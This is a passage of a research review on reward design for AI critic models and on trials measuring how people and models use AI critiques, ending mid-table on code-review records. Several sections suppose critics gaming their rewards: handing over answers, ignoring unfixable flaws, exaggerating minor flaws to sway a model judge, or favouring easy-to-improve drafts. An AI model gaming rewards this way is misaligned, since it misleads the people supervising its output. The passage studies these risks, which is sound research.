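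Human evaluators compared critiques and revisions for 200 answers. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B by 50.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), but its lead over the critic trained on critique preferences was only 8.5 points. For revisions, its leads were almost equal, at 19.5 points over LLaMA-3-70B and 20.5 over the critic trained on critique preferences. People therefore liked the latter's critiques far better than LLaMA-3-70B's, but those critiques led to no better revisions. Yu and colleagues found that they were often thorough but gave vague suggestions.

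### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a critic that improves revisions can also identify which answers need revising. Its method, CTRL, first trains a critic on example critiques written with access to test results. It then trains the critic with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The critic and the reviser were both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic changed during training.

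The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. The researchers report fixes and breakages as shares of all programs, and the table converts them to fix and break rates.

| Critic | Programs passing after revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| CTRL, after example critiques only | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38.5% |
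| CTRL, after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 10.8% |

Only 7.88% of the original programs passed, so the break rates are based on few programs. Still, the revision reward seems to have greatly reduced how often revisions broke working code. CTRL's critiques led to no more fixes than GPT-4o's, and its advantage came from fewer breakages.

Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's verdicts. On a measure of accuracy that weights passing and failing programs equally, the critic scored 61.2 before training, 68.6 after training on example critiques and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the critic learned to criticise working programs in ways that left them working, without getting much better at recognising which programs worked.

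*Critique-RL* examined this problem directly, by training a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K with three different rewards.

| Reward | Wrong to right | Stays right | Right to wrong | Stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. The reviser changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but fixed few additional wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic became too aggressive, and the reviser fixed more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

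Expected rewards help explain this. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, and approving it leaves it unchanged. If the critic objects, the reviser breaks a right answer with probability b and fixes a wrong one with probability f. Under either of the first two rewards, objecting raises the expected reward only if (1 − p)f > pb. Under the correction reward, it does so if (1 − p)f > 0.2pb. If f is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the critic should object to answers with less than a 33% chance of being right under the first two rewards, and less than a 71% chance under the correction reward. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does best by approving nearly everything under the first two rewards and objecting to nearly everything under the correction reward.

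A critic that could tell them apart would score higher under all three rewards, so none of the rewards discourages good verdicts. But the verdict affects the reward only through the reviser's behaviour, which may be too weak a signal to learn from.

### Adding a reward for the verdict

*Critique-RL* therefore splits training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Before revision, 36.9% of the MATH answers and 50.0% of the AQuA answers were correct.

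| Critic's training | MATH: correct verdicts | MATH: accuracy after revision | AQuA: correct verdicts | AQuA: accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 66.5% | 44.2% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| Revision reward only (CTRL's method) | 69.3% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 53.5% |
| Verdict reward only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Verdict reward, then revision reward only | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
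| Both rewards from the start | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

The revision reward alone improved verdicts by 2.8 points on MATH and 0.2 on AQuA. But when the second stage used only the revision reward, the share of correct verdicts on AQuA fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, slightly below its level before any reinforcement learning. So the revision reward is a poor way to teach a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, at least with models of this size.

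The critics differ much less in final accuracy than in their verdicts. Training with only the revision reward led to about the same final accuracy as training with only the verdict reward. The two-stage critics trained for up to 500 steps in each stage, so part of their lead over the single-stage critics may come from longer training.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with two rewards. (The first author is not the Tang of *RealCritic*.) A critic gets a verdict reward of 1 for correctly judging whether an answer is right. If the answer was wrong and the critic said so, it also gets a revision reward equal to the share of eight revisions that are correct. To control for training time, they trained critics on the verdict reward for 600 steps, then for 300 more with or without the revision reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the critic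 and the reviser were both based on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, trained longer | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Measured against the longer-trained control, the revision reward adds between 1.3 and 2.1 points, which is 14% to 24% of the total improvement over the original answers. Without that control, it would seem to add between 2.7 and 4.3 points. In a repeat of the experiment with a reasoning model (a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), adding the revision reward changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the three tests. The repeat had no longer-trained control, so even the 1.2-point gain may come from extra training.

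More accurate verdicts alone did little to improve revisions. After training on example critiques, the Qwen critic gave correct verdicts on 80.6% of AIME 2025 answers, up from 51.8%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Revisions improved much more during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. Its average output also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The critic may have learned to check solutions step by step to get the verdict right, and this checking probably improved its advice too.

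Meng and colleagues also found that WebLoop worked best when the critic learned to judge pages before learning to improve them. A version trained only on the revision reward had larger revision gains than full WebLoop but produced worse pages.

| Benchmark | Critic's reward | First draft | After revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRise | Revision only | 34.3 | 38.0 | +3.7 |
| WebRise | Full WebLoop | 39.1 | 41.5 | +2.4 |
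| WebGen-Bench | Revision only | 22.7 | 34.6 | +11.9 |
| WebGen-Bench | Full WebLoop | 34.2 | 38.9 | +4.7 |

Anyone who chose between these systems by revision gain would pick the worse one. WebLoop's critic also writes the drafts, so rewarding the gain could encourage it to write poor drafts that are easy to improve. There is no sign that this happened here, as the drafts scored about as well as those of the model trained without critiques.

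### Giving credit only for sound critiques

A false critique can still precede a correct revision, and a reward based on the revision then reinforces the false critique. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, presented at the ACL conference, tried to prevent this. In their method, SCOP, one model solves a problem, criticises its solution and writes n corrections. If m of them are correct, then:

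critique reward = m/n + h

Here h is −1 if hand-written rules detect an invented claim in the critique, and 0 otherwise. A critique with a detected invented claim therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0 even if every correction succeeds, the same as a critique with no invented claims whose corrections all fail.

SCOP's average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems was 5.4 points higher than the best competing method's with one 7-billion-parameter model, and 3.7 points higher with another. SCOP also rewards correct first solutions and correct final answers, so these results don't show how much the penalty contributed. Hand-written rules can catch only the kinds of invented faults that someone anticipated, so the critic may learn to invent other kinds.

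*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses a model judge for a similar purpose in open-ended writing. The judge reads the task, the original, the critique and the revision, and gives four preliminary scores:

- **Validity:** whether the critique describes the response accurately and makes specific, important and practical points.
- **Uptake:** whether the reviser did what the critique asked.
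- **Targeted improvement:** whether the revision is better in the respect that the critique addressed.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the critique and revision still fit the original task.

The judge then gives a single overall score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). Only this overall score is used as the reward. If a critic asks the reviser to add a rival to a story but the reviser fixes the ending instead, a reward based only on improvement would credit the critic for the better ending. TAISCORE should not, because the reviser ignored the request.

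The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with TAISCORE and two others, one rewarded only for revision gain and the other only for critique quality. They then used each critic's revisions to train the reviser to write better first drafts, keeping only revisions that a judge preferred to the original. The table shows the results on WritingBench, where the reviser's drafts scored 72.33 before this training.

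| Critic | Revision gain before training the reviser | First-draft score after training the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 120B critic | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for revision gain | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded with TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 |

TAISCORE came first on both measures, but its lead over the gain reward shrank from 0.67 to 0.33 points once the reviser had learned from the revisions. The untrained critic also moved from last place to third. One likely reason is that discarding the worse revisions hid some of the critics' bad advice.

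The standard deviation of about 0.1 mentioned earlier comes from generating three sets of responses with the same trained model. It doesn't include variation between training runs, which could easily matter for a lead of 0.33. The gain reward was also coarser than TAISCORE's ten-point scale, since the judge marked each revision only as worse, equal or better. If all four critiques led to better revisions, they got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. TAISCORE could still separate them, so part of its advantage may come from finer scoring. A fairer comparison would score the gain on ten points too.

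### Advice that suits one reviser

A critic trained with one reviser may learn which advice that reviser can follow. To test this, the same researchers trained three copies of the 8-billion-parameter critic, each with a different reviser, and used all three to improve Qwen3-8B.

| Reviser used to train the critic | Qwen3-8B's improvement |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 |

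Qwen3-8B improved most with the critic trained for it and least with the critic trained for the least similar model. The untrained 120-billion-parameter critic led to an improvement of 3.08, more than either critic trained for another model.

The researchers conclude that matching the critic to the reviser matters. That may be right, but the revisers also get larger down the table. A critic might learn more from a larger reviser because that reviser carries out good advice more reliably, in which case the critic trained with the largest reviser might be the best one for all three. Each critic also trained on its own reviser's drafts, so it may have learned to spot that model's typical faults rather than to give advice the model can follow. Testing all three critics with all three revisers would help separate these explanations.

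In Xie and colleagues' results, training appears to have made a critic better for one reviser and worse for another. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, training with CTRL raised the share of programs passing after revision from 32.1% to 33.2% when Qwen2.5-Coder was the reviser, but lowered it from 35.4% to 33.4% when GPT-4o was the reviser. On CodeContests, training helped both revisers, and GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.2% with the untrained critic to 23.0% with the trained one. Training therefore probably caused some overfitting to a reviser, but the trained critics kept much of their value with other revisers.

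Training with several revisers may reduce the problem. RCO's critics were trained with four revisers and also helped a fifth, LLaMA-3-70B, that was not used in training. That reviser did worse with critiques from critics trained on critique preferences than with no critique.

Rewarding a critic for improved revisions also gives it an incentive to pass over flaws that its reviser can't fix. None of these studies measured whether the trained critics did this, but researchers could check by planting flaws that range from easy to hard to fix and counting how many of each the critic reports before and after training.

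### Handing over the answer

If the task is 52 − 27, a critic can write "the answer is 25" instead of explaining how to borrow a ten. Suppose the critic solves 80% of such problems, and the reviser succeeds 60% of the time when given a correct explanation without the answer. Giving the answer then earns an average reward of up to 0.8, while explaining the mistake earns at most 0.6, so training on revision reward would favour giving the answer.

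Critics do leak answers in some settings. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, small critics that could see the correct answer tended to reveal it. *RefCritic* lists answer leakage among the known problems of model critics and uses rules to remove critiques that risked leaking the solution from the first-stage training examples. But the reward in the later stage does not penalize leakage, so training could reintroduce it.

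None of the main experiments measured how often critics hand over answers before and after training, so it is unknown whether training made this more common. Some results are consistent with an increase. On GSM8K, revised answers were correct 54.4% of the time without a critique and 71.0% of the time with one from RCO's LLaMA-3-8B critic. Three of the five revisers were older LLaMA-2 models, so the critic may have solved problems that they couldn't. With CTRL, revised programs were less similar to the originals than they were after self-critique (0.31 against 0.48 on a similarity scale). The critic evidently prompted larger rewrites, and it may have supplied much of the new solution. Neither result is direct evidence that critics handed over answers, because a good explanation could have the same effects.

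Handover matters a great deal if the purpose is to help people supervise a model, though it may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers. A person who can't check the original answer probably can't check the critic's replacement either. The critic's prompt in the TAISCORE study includes the instruction "Do not rewrite the response", but training can weaken instruction-following if breaking instructions earns a higher reward. A stronger safeguard would be to remove any final answer or replacement text from the critique before the reviser sees it, as Jiang and colleagues did with their masked feedback.

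### Pleasing the judge

A critic has little room to gain reward through style when answer keys or software tests score the revisions, but more when a model judges them. Pan and colleagues' critic, which was also the judge, overrated the revised essays even without any training. Training a critic against a judge could make the overrating worse, though none of the studies here has clearly shown this.

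TAISCORE may have an extra risk because its judge reads the critique. A critic could make a minor flaw sound serious, and the judge might then overrate the repair and raise the critic's reward. A judge that compares only the original and the revision can't be misled this way.

The researchers checked the judge, gpt-oss-120B, against Claude Opus 4.8. Both models scored four critiques and the resulting revisions for each of 200 prompts. Their top choices overlapped on 89.5% of the prompts, and they agreed on 77.9% of the pairs in which neither gave a tie. The 89.5% figure is generous because tied top scores counted as an overlap if the two judges shared any candidate. More importantly, the critiques came from the standard Qwen3-8B model, not from a critic trained to earn high scores. The check shows that the judges broadly agree on ordinary critiques, but to detect exploitation, researchers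 would have to repeat it with the trained critic and see whether agreement falls.

Other evidence suggests that the critics learned more than the preferences of a single judge. Yu and colleagues trained RCO critics with several different judges, and GPT-4 rated the revisions almost equally, except for those guided by the critic trained with the least accurate judge. The judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The earlier test with shuffled critiques also suggests that the TAISCORE critic did more than request a style the judge preferred.

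Human readers also preferred the results of TAISCORE training. Three students compared responses to 50 WritingBench prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the reviser trained with the TAISCORE critic to the original model on 42 prompts, preferred the original on 3, and tied on 5. They also preferred it to the reviser trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic, which had no critic training, by 35 prompts to 7. The students did not compare it with the reviser whose critic was rewarded for revision gain alone, so the claim that TAISCORE is a better reward than revision gain still depends on model judges.

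## Randomised trials with human revisers

Most of the revisers discussed so far have been language models, which can revise the same draft once with a critique and once without, because each run starts afresh. People can't forget a critique they have read, so to measure its effect researchers need to assign people at random to two groups, give critiques to only one group, and compare the average revision gains.

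People also choose what to act on. Someone with ten minutes left before a deadline may fix the two easiest points and skip the rest, or never open the critique. In *Feedback from Generative AI* (Jansen, Horbach and Meyer, 2025), about half of the 14,236 pupils who received AI feedback on their writing didn't change a single character. Others may reject sound advice because they distrust its source, or accept false advice because it sounds confident, as many participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did with wrong answers. People also learn from critiques. A student who reads that a tax burdens sellers as well as buyers may remember it in the next essay, but a score for the current essay doesn't measure that benefit.

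Reports of these trials often merge three outcomes: the person changed something, the change followed the critique, and the work got better. These don't always occur together. Suppose a critic asks several students to explain in their essays who bears a tax. One might only correct some spelling, which ignores the critique. Another might add a wrong explanation, which follows the critique without improving the essay. A third might improve the essay with a graph the critic didn't ask for. Each outcome needs a control group, because people without a critique also make changes, including some that a critic would have suggested.

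### Comparing the groups as assigned

Suppose researchers pick 100 of 200 students at random to receive feedback. Each group of 100 contains 40 diligent students, who improve their essays by 10 points with or without feedback, and 60 hurried ones, who improve theirs by 2. The feedback is useless, but all the diligent students who receive it follow it and none of the hurried ones do. Both groups gain 5.2 points on average, so comparing them correctly shows no effect. Comparing followers with non-followers within the feedback group would wrongly suggest that the feedback adds 8 points, because followers gain 10 and the others gain 2.

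The people who followed the advice were more diligent, and their diligence produced the gain. Randomisation balances such traits between the two groups, but only if researchers analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the feedback. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

An intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering feedback, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. If 40 of the 100 revisers offered feedback followed it and gained 5 points from it, and the other 60 gained nothing, the group averages would differ by only 2 points. Dividing that difference by the share who followed the feedback (2 ÷ 0.4) gives the 5-point effect among those who followed it, as long as the offer did nothing for the others and nobody in the control group got the feedback.

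### AI feedback to peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version in 2026. The text being revised was itself a critique, a reviewer's report on a submitted paper. An AI agent acted as the critic and the human reviewer as the reviser.

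The agent used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted comments on the review, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The comments could address three faults: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the agent not to suggest new criticisms of the paper. In practice, most of its comments were requests for more specificity, because it could point out a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the paper as proof.

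One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The agent pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2-7B, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. In another case, the agent offered two sample questions about extending a method to object detection, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 reviews in the feedback group, about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. It judged another 2,692 already good enough, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed automated quality checks. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback, and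 reviewers were free to ignore it.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% changed their text, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This doesn't compare the groups exactly as randomised, because it leaves out reviews that the agent judged good enough, while similar reviews remain in the control group. But even if none of the excluded reviewers changed anything, the share for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the share of reviewers who edited by at least 13 percentage points.

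It is less certain why the reviewers edited their reviews. A message arriving an hour after submission might prompt a second look regardless of its content, and the trial had no placebo message to test for this. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used surveys and interviews to study how reviewers responded to such a tool in a live review process. Interviews can suggest why people take or refuse advice, but they can't establish what the same people would have written without it.

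To measure uptake, Thakkar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 check which suggestions appeared in the edited reviews. It found at least one in 89% of those reviews and 12,222 in total. That total is two thirds of the suggestions made to reviewers who edited, but fewer than a fifth of the 69,836 made to all reviewers. Some of the reviewers who edited would have clarified the same points without the feedback. The researchers could have estimated how many by generating feedback for the control reviews too, withholding it, and counting how often those reviewers made the suggested changes.

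The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 edited reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the edited version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The gain was therefore measured only among people who followed the advice, which is the same weakness as in the comparison of diligent and hurried students. Control reviewers who edited their reviews may also have improved them, but nobody compared their versions. Length may also have swayed the two judges. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which length strongly influenced how people rated peer reviews.

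The two kinds of comparison give very different results for review length in this paper. Reviewers who edited after feedback added 80 words on average, the figure in the abstract. Compared by assignment, the feedback group added 21 words and the control group 7, a difference of 14. Most of the 80 words probably reflect what reviewers add whenever they edit, even without feedback. If control reviewers who didn't edit added about 2 words each, as non-editors in the feedback group did, then control reviewers who did edit must have added about 54.

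Thakkar and colleagues also followed the reviews into the three-week period in which authors reply to reviewers and reviewers can respond.

| Outcome | Control | Assigned to feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of the reviewer's response, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The differences in length are statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance isn't. (For acceptance, a paper counts as assigned to feedback if at least one of its reviews was.) The researchers plausibly read the longer replies as a sign of more engaged discussion, but a reviewer who asks for more detail also gives the authors more to write about, whether or not the detail is worth having. A more direct test would draw reviews at random from both groups, whether or not they were edited, and have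 experts rate them blind.

### Students revising their essays

Student trials more often score the revised work. An early example is *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024). According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which reviews research on AI feedback, the trial randomised 459 tenth-grade students who were learning English. One group revised an argumentative essay using feedback from GPT-3.5, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. Revisions were better with the feedback (Cohen's d = 0.19).

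Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effect is small, but the baseline is a control group that received no critique.

The same review describes a trial in which 269 trainee teachers in Germany justified a recommendation for a fictitious pupil. Those given feedback adapted to their answers gave better justifications than those given fixed feedback, which resembles the generic-critique control used with models. The effect was again small, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.26 if the groups were the same size.

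*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Teaching assistants commented on first drafts using either a tool that judged each draft against the marking criteria and suggested comments, or a matching tool without AI suggestions. The assistants could use, edit or discard each suggestion before the student saw it. For example, one student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", where the criteria required "substitutes in consumption". The model suggested asking the student to explore the relationship further, and the assistant added "What kind of substitutes are they?"

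The researchers randomised the 11 assistants together with their class sections and swapped the conditions for the second assignment. With AI suggestions, average scores rose from 47% to 69% between drafts, and without them from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for the first draft and other factors, the researchers estimated the advantage of the AI suggestions at 5 percentage points.

They report this as an effect size (d) of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 70th. That seems too high. Final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so by the usual definition a 5-point advantage is a d of about 0.3, or a move to the 62nd percentile. The larger figure may come from dividing by only the variation left after the statistical model removes stable differences between students.

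The scores may also be biased, because GPT-4o marked both drafts using the same procedure that judged essays for the feedback tool. If that procedure wrongly requires a particular phrase, an assistant may pass on the suggestion to add it, the student may do so, and GPT-4o will then give the revised draft a higher mark. An expert who marked 60 essays by hand agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements, which suggests that it is generally accurate. Ruling out this bias, though, would require evidence that its errors didn't favour one condition.

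The students with AI-assisted feedback also received longer feedback, averaging 286 words against 157. More comments of the kind the other students received might have worked equally well. Lu and colleagues found that revisions were better when assistants adopted more of the model's criticisms, but the assistants chose how many to adopt, so the association may reflect differences between essays or assistants.

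Two smaller trials compared AI feedback with a teacher's. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025), 90 university students received feedback from a teacher, another student or a language model, without being told which. Hiding the source matters because, in earlier work the paper cites, students lowered their opinion of AI feedback after learning its source. The students rated the teacher's feedback less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds, and said they were less willing to revise in response. Yet the teacher's feedback led to the largest improvements and the model's to the smallest overall.

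*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among 70 graduate students. Feedback from a model prompted to reason step by step scored higher on a rubric than a teacher's feedback, but students who received it didn't improve their essays significantly more. But the trial had only about 23 students in each of its three groups, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around 0.8 standard deviations, and can't show that the two kinds of feedback were equally useful.

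### Later work without help

A student can improve an essay by following a comment they don't understand. To find out whether they learned anything, researchers have to test them again without the critic.

Lu and colleagues gave students an optional quiz the day after the final draft was due, and markers graded it without knowing who had received AI-assisted feedback. The adjusted difference between the conditions was −0.7 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, so better revisions in this course brought no measurable gain in knowledge. The model also adjusts for the quality of the final draft, which could hide learning that came from writing a better revision. But in the model, a draft scoring 5 points higher goes with a quiz score less than half a point higher, so the adjustment could have hidden little of that learning.

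*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) measured uptake, improvement and later unaided work separately. Ates registered the analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned each of 48 course sections at four universities, with 1,176 first-year science students in total, to one of four kinds of feedback. Over six weeks, students wrote and revised three short scientific arguments. In the tenth week, they wrote another on a new topic, under supervision and without AI or internet access.

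The AI feedback came from GPT-5, configured to criticise the draft without rewriting it. In the table, uptake combines four standardised measures, including the time students spent reading feedback and the share of their substantive changes that coders could trace to it. The revision gain is the average change on a scale from 4 to 16, and the later task uses the same scale.

| Feedback | Uptake | Revision gain | Score on the later task |
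|---|---|---|---|
| From two other students | −0.06 | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| From AI | −0.02 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| From AI, after self-evaluation | 0.24 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| From AI, after self-evaluation and feedback from two students | 0.31 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Plain AI feedback produced a larger revision gain than feedback from other students (d = 0.25), though uptake was about the same. On the later task, the plain AI feedback group scored slightly lower than the peer feedback group, although that difference could easily be chance. A revision test alone would have favoured the AI critic. Students in the peer condition may have scored higher on the later task because they also reviewed two classmates' drafts each time and learned from doing so. Weidlich and colleagues controlled for this kind of learning in their trial.

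The second and third rows of the table are the most useful for judging critiques, because the same model gave feedback under the same instructions in both. The students who first had to evaluate their own drafts gained 0.66 points more in revision and scored 1.15 points higher on the later task. The critic's measured value therefore depended heavily on what the revisers did before they read the critique.

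However, the self-evaluation may have helped even without the critique. No group evaluated their drafts and then revised without AI feedback, and Ates acknowledges that the extra steps took extra time and thought. The uptake scores are not fully comparable either. Coders could count a change as following feedback if it addressed a point from the student's own self-evaluation, so students who had written one had more points to match. Ates estimates that higher uptake explains part of the better results, but the researchers randomised the kind of feedback, not the uptake. More motivated students may have followed more of the feedback and also worked harder on the rest of their revisions.

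### Professionals revising their own papers

The ICLR reviewers were professionals, but they were revising short reports. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested AI feedback on researchers' own papers. They randomised 34,340 preprints (papers posted online before or alongside journal publication) and analysed the 31,020 that authors hadn't already updated when the feedback went out. Leaving out the others doesn't undermine the comparison, because those updates came before the feedback. For 15,542 of the analysed papers, the authors received an email with a private link to AI feedback, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check; for the rest, they received nothing.

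Over the next month, authors posted 44 revised versions per 1,000 papers in the feedback group and 39 per 1,000 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, or about 75 extra revisions across more than 15,000 papers. Because the comparison is by assignment, it includes everyone who never opened the email. Timing probably also kept the increase small. The ICLR reviewers received the agent's feedback an hour after submitting, mostly with a deadline still ahead, while these authors received theirs one to five months after posting.

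The trial shows that some authors changed something, but not that they followed the critique. Any email about a paper might remind its authors to upload a version they had already prepared. Wang and colleagues considered a placebo email but thought authors would dismiss one without content as spam. Including a link to general writing advice for the author's field in the email might have avoided that problem.

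The researchers give two reasons to think the content of the feedback mattered. First, treated authors' later papers showed slightly more signs of AI-written text, but an email demonstrating AI feedback could encourage AI use even if its advice was poor. Second, edits in the feedback group tended to be more substantive, with more changes concerning ethics and novelty. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and the increases "directional".

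Nobody scored whether the papers improved. A blind comparison of the two groups would be fair, but it would have almost no chance of detecting an improvement, since the feedback led to only one extra revision per 200 papers. Comparing only the revised papers would bring back the problem that people choose whether to follow feedback.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) includes expert scores. Researchers wrote and then revised research proposals with either an AI or another person. The study defines its comparison of interest as the revision gain with an AI partner minus the gain with a human partner, which is the right comparison for this purpose. Averaged over the original and revised versions, proposals written with an AI scored 0.04 points higher than those written with a person (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). But the partners helped to write the proposals as well as improve them, so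 these scores can't isolate the value of a critique.

There seems to be no published trial in which professionals received a model's critique of their own work, experts scored the revisions blind, and participants were analysed in the groups to which they were assigned. There also seems to be none in which professionals revised a model's work using another model's critique, although human overseers would do something close to this. In Ling and colleagues' study with finance professionals, people wrote the critiques and a model made the revisions.

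## Records of developers acting on AI code review

Programmers now revise their code in response to AI critiques every day, and the sites that host the code record both the critiques and the revisions. On GitHub, for example, a developer proposes changes to a project by submitting a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it. An AI reviewer can comment on particular lines. If the developer then submits further edits, researchers can check whether those edits changed the lines it commented on.

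In these records, the AI reviewer is the critic and the developer is the reviser. The records cover far more critiques than any trial, but the comments were not randomly assigned, so the records don't show whether a comment caused what the developer did next. They also lack scores for the code before and after revision. The usual measure is the share of comments that developers acted on, which doesn't show how much the code improved.

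### The outdated rate at ByteDance

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that ByteDance built for its own programmers, more than 12,000 of whom used it each week. One model checks code changes against 219 rules, and a second discards findings it classifies as wrong. In the paper's example, the system flags the variable name "radious" as a misspelling of "radius".

The researchers measure its success with the outdated rate:

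outdated rate = comments whose flagged lines later changed / comments that developers saw

The measure covers comments that developers saw within a one-week window. A comment counts as acted on if any of the lines it flagged later changed. For code in Go, one of ByteDance's main languages, the rate stayed at around 15% for ten weeks and reached 26.7% by week 18. When human reviewers at the company flagged code, it changed 35% to 46% of the time. The paper gives no total number of comments, but its percentages for each type of issue imply about 31,000.

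Part of the rise came because the researchers, from week 14, removed rules that performed poorly, including some that produced accurate comments but led to few changes. Removing such rules spares developers some annoyance, but it also raises the rate without improving any comments. Suppose developers act on 30 of 100 comments about crashes and 10 of 100 about security, an overall rate of 20%. Dropping the security rule raises the rate to 30%, although developers now fix 30 problems instead of 40.

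### Labels at Beko

An older study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), relied on what developers reported. It followed three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company that had adopted a review bot based on GPT-4. Beko required developers to label every comment on their pull requests. Of the 1,408 bot comments analysed, developers labelled 73.8% "Resolved", meaning that they had made the suggested change. The share ranged from 55% to 90% between projects.

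The number of edits gives some reason to doubt these labels. Developers marked about 1,040 comments "Resolved", but the researchers counted only 157 commits (batches of edits) made after the bot or a human reviewer had commented. One commit can address several comments, but these commits would have had to address more than six each, on average. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" when another label was correct.

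### Public repositories

Three later studies used public projects on GitHub. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined four early review tools that projects can add to their GitHub workflows. A language model read each comment and the later changes to the file, and judged whether the developer had addressed at least one specific suggestion. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the model was correct about 91% of the time.

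*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that contained replacement code. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if the developer changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived until someone merged the pull request. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used a much looser criterion: whether anyone on the project had marked the comment's discussion thread as resolved.

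| Study | AI comments | What counted as acting on a comment | Share for AI | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Xu and colleagues | about 31,000 (implied) | A flagged line later changed | 26.7% (Go, week 18) | 35–46% |
| Cihan and colleagues | 1,408 | The author labelled it "Resolved" | 73.8% | not measured |
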